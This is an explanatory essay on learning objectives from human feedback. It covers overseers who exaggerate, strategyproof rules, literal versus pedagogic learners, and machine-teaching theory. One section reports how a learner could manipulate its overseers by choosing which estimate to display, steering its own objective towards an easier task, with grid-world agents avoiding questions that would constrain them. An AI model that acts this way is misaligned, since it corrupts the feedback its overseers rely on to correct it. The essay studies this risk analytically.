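Overseers can also push against a display. Suppose the assistant's estimate of two pages rests on its starting guess and one earlier report, and the manager wants three. An honest report of 3 would bring the average to (2 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3, or 2.33. A report of 5 would bring it to exactly 3. In general, if the estimate m rests on n reports, the manager should report

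θ + n(θ − m)

This is the earlier formula with λ = −n, so the manager now leans away from the screen.

When there is one overseer and the learner simply averages, exaggerating is a good way to teach, because the estimate reaches the right value in one step and the average divides any noise in the report by n + 1. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) presents behavioural evidence that people do something similar with recommender systems. Users change their behaviour to shape what they will see later, and the paper describes them as trying to help the algorithm learn their tastes.

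Problems arise when the learner isn't the simple averager the manager assumes. A learner that took the latest report at face value would write five pages. One that corrected for a pull of 0.5 would interpret a report of 5, given after a display of 2, as a true wish for 8 pages, and its average would overshoot to 4. The report the manager needs to give can also exceed the scale. If the estimate of two pages rested on nine reports, the manager would have to ask for 12.

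The problem is worse when several overseers disagree. Say two managers share the assistant, which averages the lengths they ask for on a scale from 0 to 10 pages. One wants 3 pages and the other wants 9, so honest reports would give 6. The first manager gains by reporting less than 3, and the second responds by reporting more than 9, until they reach 0 and 10 and the average is 5. Neither can then get closer to what they want by changing only their own report. The assistant also learns little about their preferences, because managers who wanted 4 and 6 pages would have sent the same two numbers. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2008), in *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games*, call this kind of contest a "tug-of-war".

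The average can be more accurate than the individual reports. Renault and Trannoy show that if people's true wishes average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome of such a contest is within about 0.2 of that in the limit of many people. If the outcome is x, then a share x of them must be reporting 1, all of whom want at least x. The average wish is therefore at least x², so x can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. The same argument applied to the people reporting 0 gives a minimum of about 0.29.

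A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing RLHF methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeler can make the final result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a labeler who disagrees strongly with everyone else gets their way by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

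The labelers in this model never see the learner's estimate, which is a serious objection to blind feedback as a cure for exaggeration. People who know roughly what others want can exaggerate without seeing the estimate. Each manager in the two-manager contest needs to know only which side of the average they are on.

Still, hiding the estimate makes it harder for overseers to work out which false report would get the result they want. The lone manager could calculate a report of 5 only because the screen showed 2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. They also need to know how far the current result is from what they want, and a display shows them that.

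Designers could instead choose a rule that makes exaggeration pointless. If three overseers want 3, 4 and 9 pages and the learner takes the median, it settles on 4, and the third overseer gains nothing by reporting 10. When honest reporting is each overseer's best choice whatever the others report, seeing the estimate gives nobody a reason to lie. This removes the strategic argument against showing the estimate, although the pull described earlier may remain.

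Such rules also have drawbacks. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that the median resists manipulation but can produce inconsistent results when the issues are connected. For example, the median lengths for each part of the notes need not add up to the median length for the whole. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers can do k times worse than the best available result. A classic theorem about voting implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options. The researchers therefore use a median-based method that is only approximately strategyproof. Under certain assumptions about the data and the available behaviour, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeler answers more questions.

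The form of the question also affects how much overseers can exaggerate. A manager who compares two sets of notes can't overstate a preference by answering "5". *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule when labelers can misreport only which option they prefer and not how strongly. In practice, labelers can still exaggerate somewhat, because learners infer how strongly they prefer an option from how often they choose it. A manager who would honestly pick the fuller notes nine times in ten can exaggerate by picking them every time.

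Another remedy is to reward accuracy. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, begin with the example of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast. They design a system that gives more weight to workers whose past answers proved correct, and prove that it makes honest answers worthwhile. In one application, workers report traffic, and road sensors later reveal whether a route was congested. Values can't be checked this way, because no later measurement will show how long the manager wanted the notes to be.

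### A learner that chooses what to show

The arguments so far concern the overseer's behaviour. A learner may also have something to gain from the overseer's feedback, in which case it could use the choice of display to secure that gain.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective while acting on it. Its running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The first answer is final. The child would score 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor, each by that career's own measure of success, so the child does better if the parent says "banker".

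Suppose a child knows that, if asked which career the child should pursue, their mother would say "banker" and their father "doctor". The child can then choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the objective it expects to end up with, averaged over all possible outcomes, and unriggable if they can't.

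Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose side depends on a coin flip. It is normally rewarded for winning, but before the flip it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, the objectives "white wins" and "black wins" each have a probability of one half, so the swap doesn't change the average objective. The program still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

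The safest kind of process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the environment fixes the right objective and the agent's actions can only help reveal it. For instance, if the parents always agree, the child learns the same thing from either. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested small agents on a grid where they could ask a mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Bankers were rewarded for reaching money and doctors for reaching a stethoscope, with a small penalty for every step. The mother's answer was treated as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, it gave the two careers equal weight, so it could collect the money and score 4.9 by its own count. It scored −0.1 by the correct objective, while an agent with an uninfluenceable process scored 0.9. When the parents'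 answers were independent coin flips, which makes the process unriggable, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It averaged 2.45 by the correct objective, while the agent with the uninfluenceable process averaged 5.0.

Showing the estimate can make learning riggable in the same way. Suppose λ = 0.5 for the manager who wants three pages, and the assistant scores better on short notes. If the assistant shows an estimate of one page, the manager's reports will average two pages, and if it shows three, they will average three. The assistant can therefore shift its own objective towards the easier task by choosing what to show. Blind reports average three pages regardless of which length the assistant scores better on, and so do reports that the assistant has corrected for a known λ.

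Blind feedback also resembles the remedy Armstrong and colleagues propose, which is to tell an agent to maximise the reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can tamper with the real envelope, but doing so doesn't help it learn what people would have written. Similarly, a blind report records what the manager says when the assistant has shown them nothing.

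Many current systems can't do any of this. A reward model that developers train once on stored comparisons doesn't plan, and a program that must always show its true estimate can't choose what to display. The danger applies to a system that keeps learning from its user's reactions while trying to score well on them, because every draft it shows the user also displays its estimate. Such a system can learn to manipulate without starting with a plan to do so. The agents on the grid found their strategies through Q-learning, a method of trial and error. A language model that describes its own estimate has even more room to manipulate, since its description may not match what drives its behaviour.

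Even with the estimate hidden, the assistant might still steer the result through the pairs of notes it asks the manager to compare. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make it uninfluenceable, designers would have to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They would also have to give up some of their power to step in and correct the learner, which is a large part of why an overseer would want to see the estimate.

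## The case for a learner that reads feedback literally

The first two views disagree about what the overseer should see, while the third is mainly about the learner. On this view, designers should keep the learner's reading of feedback simple and put their effort into helping people teach it. Milli and Dragan, whose example of the walk past the grass introduced literal and pedagogic teachers, make the main argument for it. They warn that specifying how people behave may be at least as hard as specifying an objective. A pedagogic learner depends more on a correct description of people than a literal one does, because it has to know that they are teaching and how they teach.

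### Four pairs of teacher and learner

Write H0 for a literal teacher, H1 for a pedagogic teacher, R0 for a literal learner and R1 for a pedagogic learner. U(H, R) is the average payoff when teacher H works with learner R. Both receive the same payoff, which can be the reward that the learner goes on to earn or the accuracy of its estimate. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

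The proof rests on three definitions. R0 is the best response to H0, meaning that no other learner gets a higher payoff with a literal teacher. H1 is an improving response to R0, meaning that it does at least as well with the literal learner as H0 does. R1 is the best response to H1. Each inequality then takes one step:

1. Since R1 is the best response to H1, replacing it with R0 can't raise the payoff: U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0).
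2. Since H1 improves on H0 when the learner is R0, going back to H0 can't raise the payoff: U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).
3. Since R0 is the best response to H0, replacing it with R1 can't raise the payoff: U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

H1 doesn't have to be the best possible way to teach, so the proof allows for a good deal of human irrationality.

The walk past the grass illustrates the ranking with numbers. The learner's penalty is the squared difference between the probability it gives to grass being off limits and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't). The odds start even, as before.

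| Average penalty | Literal learner (R0) | Pedagogic learner (R1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher (H1) | 0.056 | 0 |
| Literal teacher (H0) | 0.167 | 0.25 |

The average penalty of 0.25 comes from literal teachers who are allowed on the grass but happen to take the pavement. These cases make up a quarter of all literal teachers' walks, and in each one the pedagogic learner becomes certain that grass is forbidden and gets the full penalty of 1. A learner that ignored the walk and stayed at even odds would also average 0.25, so the pedagogic learner gains nothing from watching a literal teacher.

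### Choosing a learner without choosing the teacher

Milli and Dragan call the literal learner more robust because it does better with a pedagogic teacher, U(H1, R0), than the pedagogic learner does with a literal teacher, U(H0, R1). But this comparison changes the teacher as well as the learner, and a designer usually chooses only the learner. With either teacher, the learner that expects that teacher does at least as well as the other.

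Across these two teachers, the literal learner's lowest payoff is U(H0, R0), which the ranking places above the pedagogic learner's lowest, U(H0, R1). A designer who knows roughly how many people teach pedagogically may care more about the average payoff. In the grass example, the pedagogic learner has the lower average penalty when more than 60% of people teach pedagogically.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan with a case in which literal reading does serious harm. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, starting from a stack of two blocks. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the other.

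A person who wants the first shape puts a block at the side, but a person who wants the second shape and ignores the robot's inferences would do the same half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape is b, a literal reading can therefore raise it to at most 2b ÷ (1 + b), even if the robot assumes that people never make mistakes. When b is below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this mistake, because if they put the first block on top instead, the robot completes the same wrong shape from the other direction.

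A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, because that would leave no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape and completes that one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac award one point for each correct block and deduct one for each wrong block. The averages below use this scoring for both kinds of teacher, assuming that b matches how often people want the first shape.

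| Initial belief in the first shape (b) | Teacher | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Pedagogic | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | Literal | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | Pedagogic | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | Literal | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds for both values of b, but the sensible choice may depend on which value applies. When b is 0.3, choosing the pedagogic robot risks losing 0.1 points for a possible gain of 0.6. When b is 0.1, it risks losing 0.7 points for a possible gain of 0.2.

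Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. That control helps only people who know the signal. If a literal teacher wants the second shape but happens to start at the side, they get the first shape instead. The paper includes no tests with people, so it can't show how often this would happen.

### Demonstrations from sixty people

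Milli and Dragan checked their ranking against demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours, orange, purple and cyan, could be safe or lose them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn money for the learner's points. These teachers often visited several safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles.

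Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to a literal and a pedagogic learner. Both treated all eight reward functions as equally likely at first and ended by guessing the most likely one. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal learner did with people who were. But the literal learner also guessed slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, though not significantly. The safe reading is that the pedagogic learner gained nothing from assuming that people were teaching.

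The pedagogic learner's model of teaching used the settings that had best matched human demonstrations in earlier work. When simulated teachers followed that model exactly, the pedagogic learner outperformed the others, as the theory predicts, so the real teachers must have differed from the model.

Some of the people asked to teach hardly taught at all. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who played for themselves, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed.

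They also tried a model in which each person follows the pedagogic model on some moves and the literal one on others. An even mix fitted the whole group best, and the pedagogic learner's simulated accuracy with that mix was 97%. But individuals varied a lot, and many nearly always followed just one of the models. When the simulation included this variation, accuracy again fell to 90%.

Even at 90%, the pedagogic learner still outperformed the literal one in the simulations, so mixed teaching can't explain why it lost its lead with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner performs better when they do. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one task with eight possible objectives. The teachers also couldn't see what the learner believed, so the data don't show how they would have taught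 if they could.

### A better forecast can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses. They used the mixed model, which predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model.

They then prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer the objective worse. Their proof is an example with nine observations, which could equally be edits to meeting notes. Suppose some managers want brevity and others want completeness. Each edit cuts the notes, leaves them unchanged or adds to them.

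| What the manager wants | Cut | Unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 2 edits | 1 edit | 0 edits |
| Completeness | 0 edits | 2 edits | 4 edits |

Both models predict that managers who want brevity will shorten the notes two thirds of the time and otherwise leave them unchanged. Model 1 predicts that managers who want completeness will add to the notes two thirds of the time and otherwise leave them unchanged, which exactly matches what was observed. Model 2 incorrectly predicts that these managers will add to the notes one third of the time and leave them unchanged two thirds of the time.

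Model 1 predicts the nine edits better. It assigns them a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, four times Model 2's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

Suppose a learner uses each model in turn to infer what the managers want, starting from even odds. Under either model, a cut proves that the manager wants brevity and an addition proves that the manager wants completeness, so only the three unchanged sets of notes are ambiguous. Under Model 1, each objective has a probability of one half for these notes, so the three correct answers have a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. Under Model 2, completeness has a probability of two thirds and is the correct answer in two of the three cases. The joint probability is therefore (2/3)² × (1/3), or 0.148, so the learner infers the managers' objectives better with Model 2, even though Model 2 predicts worse.

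Model 2 does better because its mistake about behaviour cancels out a mistake in the prior. Six of the nine edits came from managers who wanted completeness, but the learner's prior gave even odds. If the prior had given completeness two thirds, Model 1 would also have scored 0.148. This problem doesn't arise when the prior is correct and the model of behaviour is fully accurate. But real learners are usually wrong about several things, so correcting one error can expose another.

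A model can also improve its predictions without learning anything about objectives. Inferring an objective depends only on how much more likely an action is under that objective than under another. Knowing that managers rarely edit on Fridays makes their edits easier to predict, but doesn't help infer what they want. Designers could instead fit the model to maximize the accuracy of its inferences. Milli and Dragan note that this is much harder to compute, because each inference involves every possible objective.

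### Adding a display

Milli and Dragan didn't test a display, so applying their theorem to one is an inference. A display might turn a literal teacher into a pedagogic one by showing what the learner still needs to know. If teaching with the display improves on teaching without it, the second step of the proof applies, and a literal learner does at least as well as before. Someone who used the display perfectly would always meet this condition, because they could ignore the display whenever it didn't help.

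People who see the robot's estimate may not ignore it. Suppose the robot in the grass example displays the route it expects, which runs along the pavement. Someone who is allowed on the grass likes both routes equally and may follow the one on the screen. The literal learner still assumes such a person would cross the grass half the time. If they follow the screen instead, the literal learner's average penalty rises from 0.167 to 0.278, which is higher than for any pair in the earlier table. A pedagogic learner's penalty would be 0.5, twice what it would be if the learner ignored the walk.

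Misunderstanding can have the same effect, as when the manager mistakes which way the assistant leans and keeps choosing the wrong lesson. The theorem also requires a shared payoff, so it doesn't cover two managers who want notes of different lengths from the same assistant. Unless the payoff includes the overseer's time, a display can satisfy the theorem and still take more time to read than it saves.

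Switching to a pedagogic learner while adding a display is riskier than adding the display alone, even though people can now see what to teach. In the grass example, the switch improves the result by 0.056 if people teach and worsens it by 0.083 if they don't. The learner would also have to assume that the manager had looked at the display, understood it and chosen the lesson accordingly. A manager who wants both brevity and completeness, but begins with lesson x only because that pair came up first, would mislead such a learner. Keeping the learner literal at first would let the designer find out how people respond to the display before relying on that response.

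### Learners that model the teacher

There is direct evidence against the literal view from an experiment in which people could see the learner's estimate. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, study a teacher who repeatedly picks one example from a small batch. An ordinary learner adjusts its estimate to fit the chosen example. Their teacher-aware learner also considers what the teacher passed over. Its adjustment is

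−η × g(chosen) − 2βη² × [g(chosen) − average g]

where g is the direction in which an example's error grows fastest and η is the size of the step. The average covers the whole batch and gives more weight to examples that the learner thought the teacher would pick. β measures how deliberate the learner takes the choice to be, and at β = 0 only the ordinary adjustment remains. Yuan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough β, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a step as the ordinary one. The main condition is that the chosen example really does bring the learner closer to the target than the runner-up would.

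In a test of this, 20 university students taught a learner which tiles on a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. At each step, they chose the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile. The students taught both kinds of learner on five maps and could see the learner's current estimate throughout. The teacher-aware learner ended closer to the true rewards and collected more reward, and both differences were significant.

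This is the opposite of what Milli and Dragan found, and the experiment's design may explain why. The learner had the exact set of nine arrows the student had rejected, whereas a learner watching someone cross a grid has to infer the alternatives. The students could also see the learner's estimate and were told to be helpful, which made them more like the teacher the algorithm was designed for. But because they saw the estimate with both learners, the experiment can't show how much seeing it contributed.

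The risk that Milli and Dragan describe appeared when a program that picked arrows at random replaced the teacher. The teacher-aware learner lost its advantage, and its results varied much more. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the learner reading too much into the examples.

A learner could also work out how each person teaches. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) simulates a listener who receives advice without knowing how far ahead the adviser is thinking. A listener that overestimates this generalises too far and does worse than one that takes the advice literally. A listener that considers several possibilities avoids this problem but draws more cautious conclusions.

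*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people. They guided tourists picking mushrooms, some for a single patch and others for several. They could name a mushroom to pick or describe a feature, such as by saying that spots are good. Sumers and colleagues then measured how much reward different listeners would earn on future patches. A literal listener averaged 0.79. Two listeners that made fixed assumptions about the adviser's time frame averaged 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the time frame from the advice averaged 0.94.

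This is the strongest human evidence for modelling the teacher, but the literal listener here is unusually limited. If told to pick the spotted red mushroom, it does so, but it picks at random in any patch without one. A literal learner in Milli and Dragan's sense would at least infer that the adviser probably likes spots or the colour red. Most of the improvement came from such instructions, so part of it reflects ordinary inference from a choice.

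Literal learners can also struggle with people who expect listeners to infer what they leave unsaid, as they did in the simulations in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024). This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking, because their pedagogic teacher adapts to a literal learner, while these speakers adapt to a listener who fills in the gaps. The simulations also support helping people to be explicit, because even sophisticated listeners did better with literal language when their vocabulary didn't quite match the speaker's.

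Overseers may well expect a language model to fill in the gaps, and they have some reason to. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 building instructions that sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. One speaker left out only what the builder could infer from the previous step. With that speaker, the models made the natural inference 89% to 98% of the time without any training on the task. With another speaker, the natural inference was right for only four of the twelve incomplete instructions.

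In a second experiment, the models could give up 5 points to ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Asking therefore guaranteed about 5 points, while guessing with the unreliable speaker would lose 3.3 on average. The best strategy was to ask the unreliable speaker about every gap and never ask the other. The models' confidence ratings in the first experiment showed that they could tell the speakers apart. Yet when they could ask questions, some asked both speakers too often and others guessed when they should have asked. A learner can therefore work out how a person communicates and still gain little, because it doesn't act on what it worked out.

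Designers can also base the model of people on data. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it which house they wanted. They found that the best simulated people for training the assistant combined imitation of recorded human play with planning. These simulated people are literal teachers in the sense that they respond to the building's state and their own goal, and don't adjust their actions to what the assistant believes.

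With such a simulated person, the assistant cut the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. It also significantly reduced real participants' work. When one person removed a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall. Evidently, a learner can draw broad lessons from a correction without assuming that the person meant to teach. However, the assistant's model of people was far from simple, so the result supports only part of the case for simplicity.

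### Training people to fit the learner

Designers can also try to change how the teacher gives feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use methods that make people better literal teachers, who answer the question the learner assumes they are answering. Most of their experiments use the driving game from the first section and its two measures, total reward and regret.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward while comparing clips, 43 saw each clip's regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their choices fitted the displayed measure significantly better than the control group's did. A learner that assumed people chose by the displayed measure also recovered a good reward function more often.

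Those numbers came from the true reward function, which the researchers had taught to all the participants. A system that is still learning could only calculate them from its own estimate, so the screen would display that estimate. If people followed these numbers as readily, their feedback would repeat the learner's early mistakes.

The researchers' other methods don't need the true reward function while people are giving feedback. In one experiment, they taught two groups of ten people to calculate either total reward or regret, then asked them to judge 50 pairs of clips. Both groups' choices fitted their model significantly better than the control group's. The learned reward functions also improved with regret but got worse with total reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of identifying a reward function from that kind of data. As in the example with nine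 edits, a better match between people and the model did not guarantee a better inference.

The training also had to carry over to new tasks, because in practice nobody knows the true reward function of the task that matters. The researchers trained new groups of ten on the driving game, then tested them on a different game. People who had learned to use total reward kept using it. Those who had learned to use regret made judgments that matched the regret model no better than the control group's did, and they reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people already judged largely by regret, so there was also less room for improvement.

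Changing the question is much easier. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards total reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers wrote a question to favour a third measure, based on how much a clip improves the expected final score. The question's only significant effect was to push people towards regret. With groups this small, designers would need to test any new wording on their own overseers before building a learner that depends on it.

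## How many examples a teacher saves by knowing the learner's hypothesis

The case for showing the estimate assumes that a teacher who knows what the learner currently believes can teach it with fewer examples. Researchers in machine teaching, the study of how to choose the best examples for a given learner, have found that the saving is zero for some standard kinds of learner and very large for others.

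### The teaching dimension

Suppose the manager wants the meeting notes to list every spending decision of $600 or more and leave out smaller ones. The assistant knows that the cut-off is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,000, but not which one. Each of the 1,000 possible cut-offs is a hypothesis. An example is an amount with its correct label, "list" or "leave out". A hypothesis is consistent with the examples if it labels all of them correctly.

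Two examples are enough. "Leave out $599" rules out every cut-off below $600, and "list $600" rules out every cut-off above it. An assistant that chose its own questions would need about ten, because each answer can at best halve the remaining cut-offs. With amounts drawn at random, it would need 1,500 examples on average before both $599 and $600 had come up. After 100 random examples, about 20 cut-offs would still fit. According to *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012), in general a learner's error shrinks roughly like 1/n with n random examples and like 1/2ⁿ with n questions of its own, while a teacher needs only two examples.

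Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, call a list of examples a teaching sequence for a target if the target is the only hypothesis consistent with it. (Later researchers often say "teaching set", since the order doesn't matter.) The teaching dimension of a class of hypotheses C is then

TD(C) = the maximum, over all targets c in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c

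The teaching dimension of the cut-offs is 2, although $1 and $1,000 need only one example each. By definition, the examples must work for any learner that only adopts hypotheses consistent with them, so the teacher and learner can't agree on a code in which, say, the first amount shown is always the cut-off. Letting the learner ask its own questions can't reduce the worst-case number of examples below the teaching dimension, because the questions and answers that identify a target are themselves a teaching sequence.

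The teaching dimension is a maximum over all targets, so one hard-to-teach target can make it large. Suppose the meetings have 50 recurring agenda items, and the assistant considers 51 rules: cover everything, or cover everything except one particular item. The single example "leave out item 31" teaches the rule with that exception. Teaching the assistant to cover everything takes 50 examples, because an example like "cover item 7" rules out only the rule that leaves out that item. Goldman and Kearns prove that when the teaching dimension is one less than the number of rules, as it is here, removing a single rule lowers it to 1.

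### When seeing the hypothesis saves nothing

The examples of $599 and $600 teach the assistant the $600 cut-off whatever it believed beforehand. An assistant whose first estimate was $50 and one whose first estimate was $900 both end at $600, because no other cut-off is consistent with both examples. Showing the manager that first estimate therefore wouldn't save any examples.

Knowing more about the learner doesn't necessarily help. Goldman and Kearns describe a model by Jackson and Tomkins in which the teacher can tailor examples to a particular learner, provided that no malicious teacher could lead the learner to a hypothesis that contradicts the examples. Even with tailored examples, the teacher has to rule out every hypothesis except the target.

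*Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares an adaptive teacher, who sees the learner's current hypothesis before choosing each example, with a non-adaptive teacher, who knows only the starting hypothesis and has to choose all the examples in advance. After each example, the learner moves to a hypothesis consistent with everything it has seen. Chen and colleagues count how many examples the learner needs to reach the target in the worst case.

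They prove that the two teachers need the same number of examples if the learner might move to any consistent hypothesis. The same is true if the learner ranks all hypotheses once and always moves to the highest-ranked one that fits (a fixed global preference).

In the agenda example, the assistant might move to any rule consistent with the examples it has seen. A manager who sees that it currently leaves out item 7 can tell it to cover item 7, but it may then leave out item 12 instead, and so on through all 50. If the assistant instead follows a fixed ranking of rules, with "cover everything" at the top and the exceptions tied below, it covers everything unless told otherwise, and a single example teaches it any exception. The ranking cuts the worst case from 50 examples to 1. To benefit from this, the manager needs to know the ranking but not the assistant's current rule.

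In general, the teacher has to rule out every hypothesis that the learner ranks at least as high as the target. If the ranking is fixed, that set of hypotheses doesn't depend on the learner's current hypothesis.

These are worst-case results, and a display can still save examples on average. In a variant of the earlier example, the manager still wants notes that are both brief and complete (C), but lesson x now rules out "brevity only" for certain and lesson y rules out "completeness only". The assistant holds one hypothesis at a time, picked at random from those that fit the lessons so far. A manager who can't see the hypothesis gives both lessons, while one who can see it stops once it is C, which takes one lesson on average.

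However, an assistant that reached C by luck hasn't ruled out the alternatives. Overseers could see this if the display included all its remaining hypotheses, but not if it showed only the best guess.

### When the next hypothesis depends on the present one

Many learners revise their hypotheses in small steps. Chen and colleagues describe such learners as having local preferences, meaning that their next hypothesis depends on their current one. Seeing the current hypothesis can then save the teacher a great many examples.

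Suppose the manager never wants a transcript attached to the notes, but the assistant attaches one whenever a meeting lasts 31 to 45 minutes. When the manager corrects the assistant for one length, it keeps attaching transcripts only for the lengths in its range on one side of the corrected one, and nobody can predict which side. It stops attaching transcripts once no lengths remain in the range.

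A manager who sees the current range can always correct its middle. The first correction, at 38 minutes, leaves 7 of the 15 lengths, the next leaves 3, then 1, then none, so four corrections are enough. A manager who can't see the range may have to correct all 15 lengths, because the assistant could always keep whichever part contains a length the manager has skipped. With 1,023 lengths, the first manager would need 10 corrections and the second might need 1,023.

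This example simplifies a proof by Chen and colleagues about a learner that has drawn two rectangles on a grid where there should be one. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the unwanted rectangle's size for an adaptive teacher, but with the size itself for a non-adaptive one. The saving is smaller in another of their problems, where the teacher steers a learner across a grid from one point to another. An adaptive teacher needs at most 15 examples for this, while any non-adaptive teacher needs at least 20.

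Local preferences aren't enough to save examples. The learner must also face ties, so that the teacher can't predict its next move. If the assistant always kept the upper part of the range, the manager could finish in four corrections, at 38, 42, 44 and 45 minutes, without seeing its estimate. Chen and colleagues make the same point about learners that follow a deterministic update rule. A teacher who knows the rule and the starting point gains nothing from seeing later hypotheses, because the teacher can calculate them.

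This matters for modern reward models, which developers usually train by making many small adjustments to the current model. In principle, someone who knew the training procedure and its random choices could calculate the result, and these theorems compare the display with a blind teacher who has unlimited time to do so. No overseer can do that for a neural network, so a display may save them far more examples than the theorems suggest.

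Chen and colleagues also tested their adaptive teacher, a program, on 200 people. The program revealed squares of a grid one at a time, and participants redrew their rectangles to fit. They needed significantly fewer squares than with a program that ignored their current drawing and tried to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. The advantage was largest when people started with two rectangles and had to learn that there was only one.

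People seem to make small revisions to their hypotheses. In one condition of a separate test with 215 participants, people could use either one or two rectangles both before and after the new squares appeared, and they kept the same number 81% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their interface may have encouraged this by letting people drag the existing edges. The study also had a program teach people, so it can't show whether a person would make equally good use of a program's hypothesis.

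### Correcting a stated hypothesis

A learner can show its hypothesis most directly by stating it and asking whether it is right. The teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample, a case that the hypothesis gets wrong. Dana Angluin introduced this model in 1988 as learning from equivalence queries. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the way developers release a language model, wait for users to flag bad responses and then release a revised version.

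How fast the learner improves depends on which counterexamples it gets. Suppose the manager wants item 31 of 50 agenda items at the top of the notes, and the assistant proposes item 7. If the manager replies only that item 7 doesn't belong there, that rules out one item, and the assistant could need 49 such replies. The manager could instead reply that item 31 belongs at the top, which gives the assistant the answer immediately. If the manager chose between these replies at random each time, the assistant would need about two counterexamples on average.

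But the manager could have said "item 31 goes at the top" without hearing the assistant's proposal. Kumar, Chen and Singla (2021) prove a more general version of this in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*. If the learner has no preference among consistent hypotheses, the number of counterexamples it needs from the best possible teacher equals the teaching dimension. If the learner ranks hypotheses in the best fixed order of preference, the number equals what a teacher would need with freely chosen examples.

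The learner's ranking explains some of the paper's results that look like large savings from hearing the hypothesis. Suppose the target is a box in d dimensions, such as a range of acceptable values for each of d features of the notes. Goldman and Kearns show that its teaching dimension is 2 + 2d, because the teacher needs two opposite corners to show how far the box extends and a point just outside each of its 2d faces. Kumar and colleagues show that a learner with a suitable ranking needs only two counterexamples, whatever d is, if the teacher chooses the best ones. For instance, a learner that prefers the smallest box that fits needs only the two corners. With random counterexamples, even the best learner needs a number that grows at least in proportion to d.

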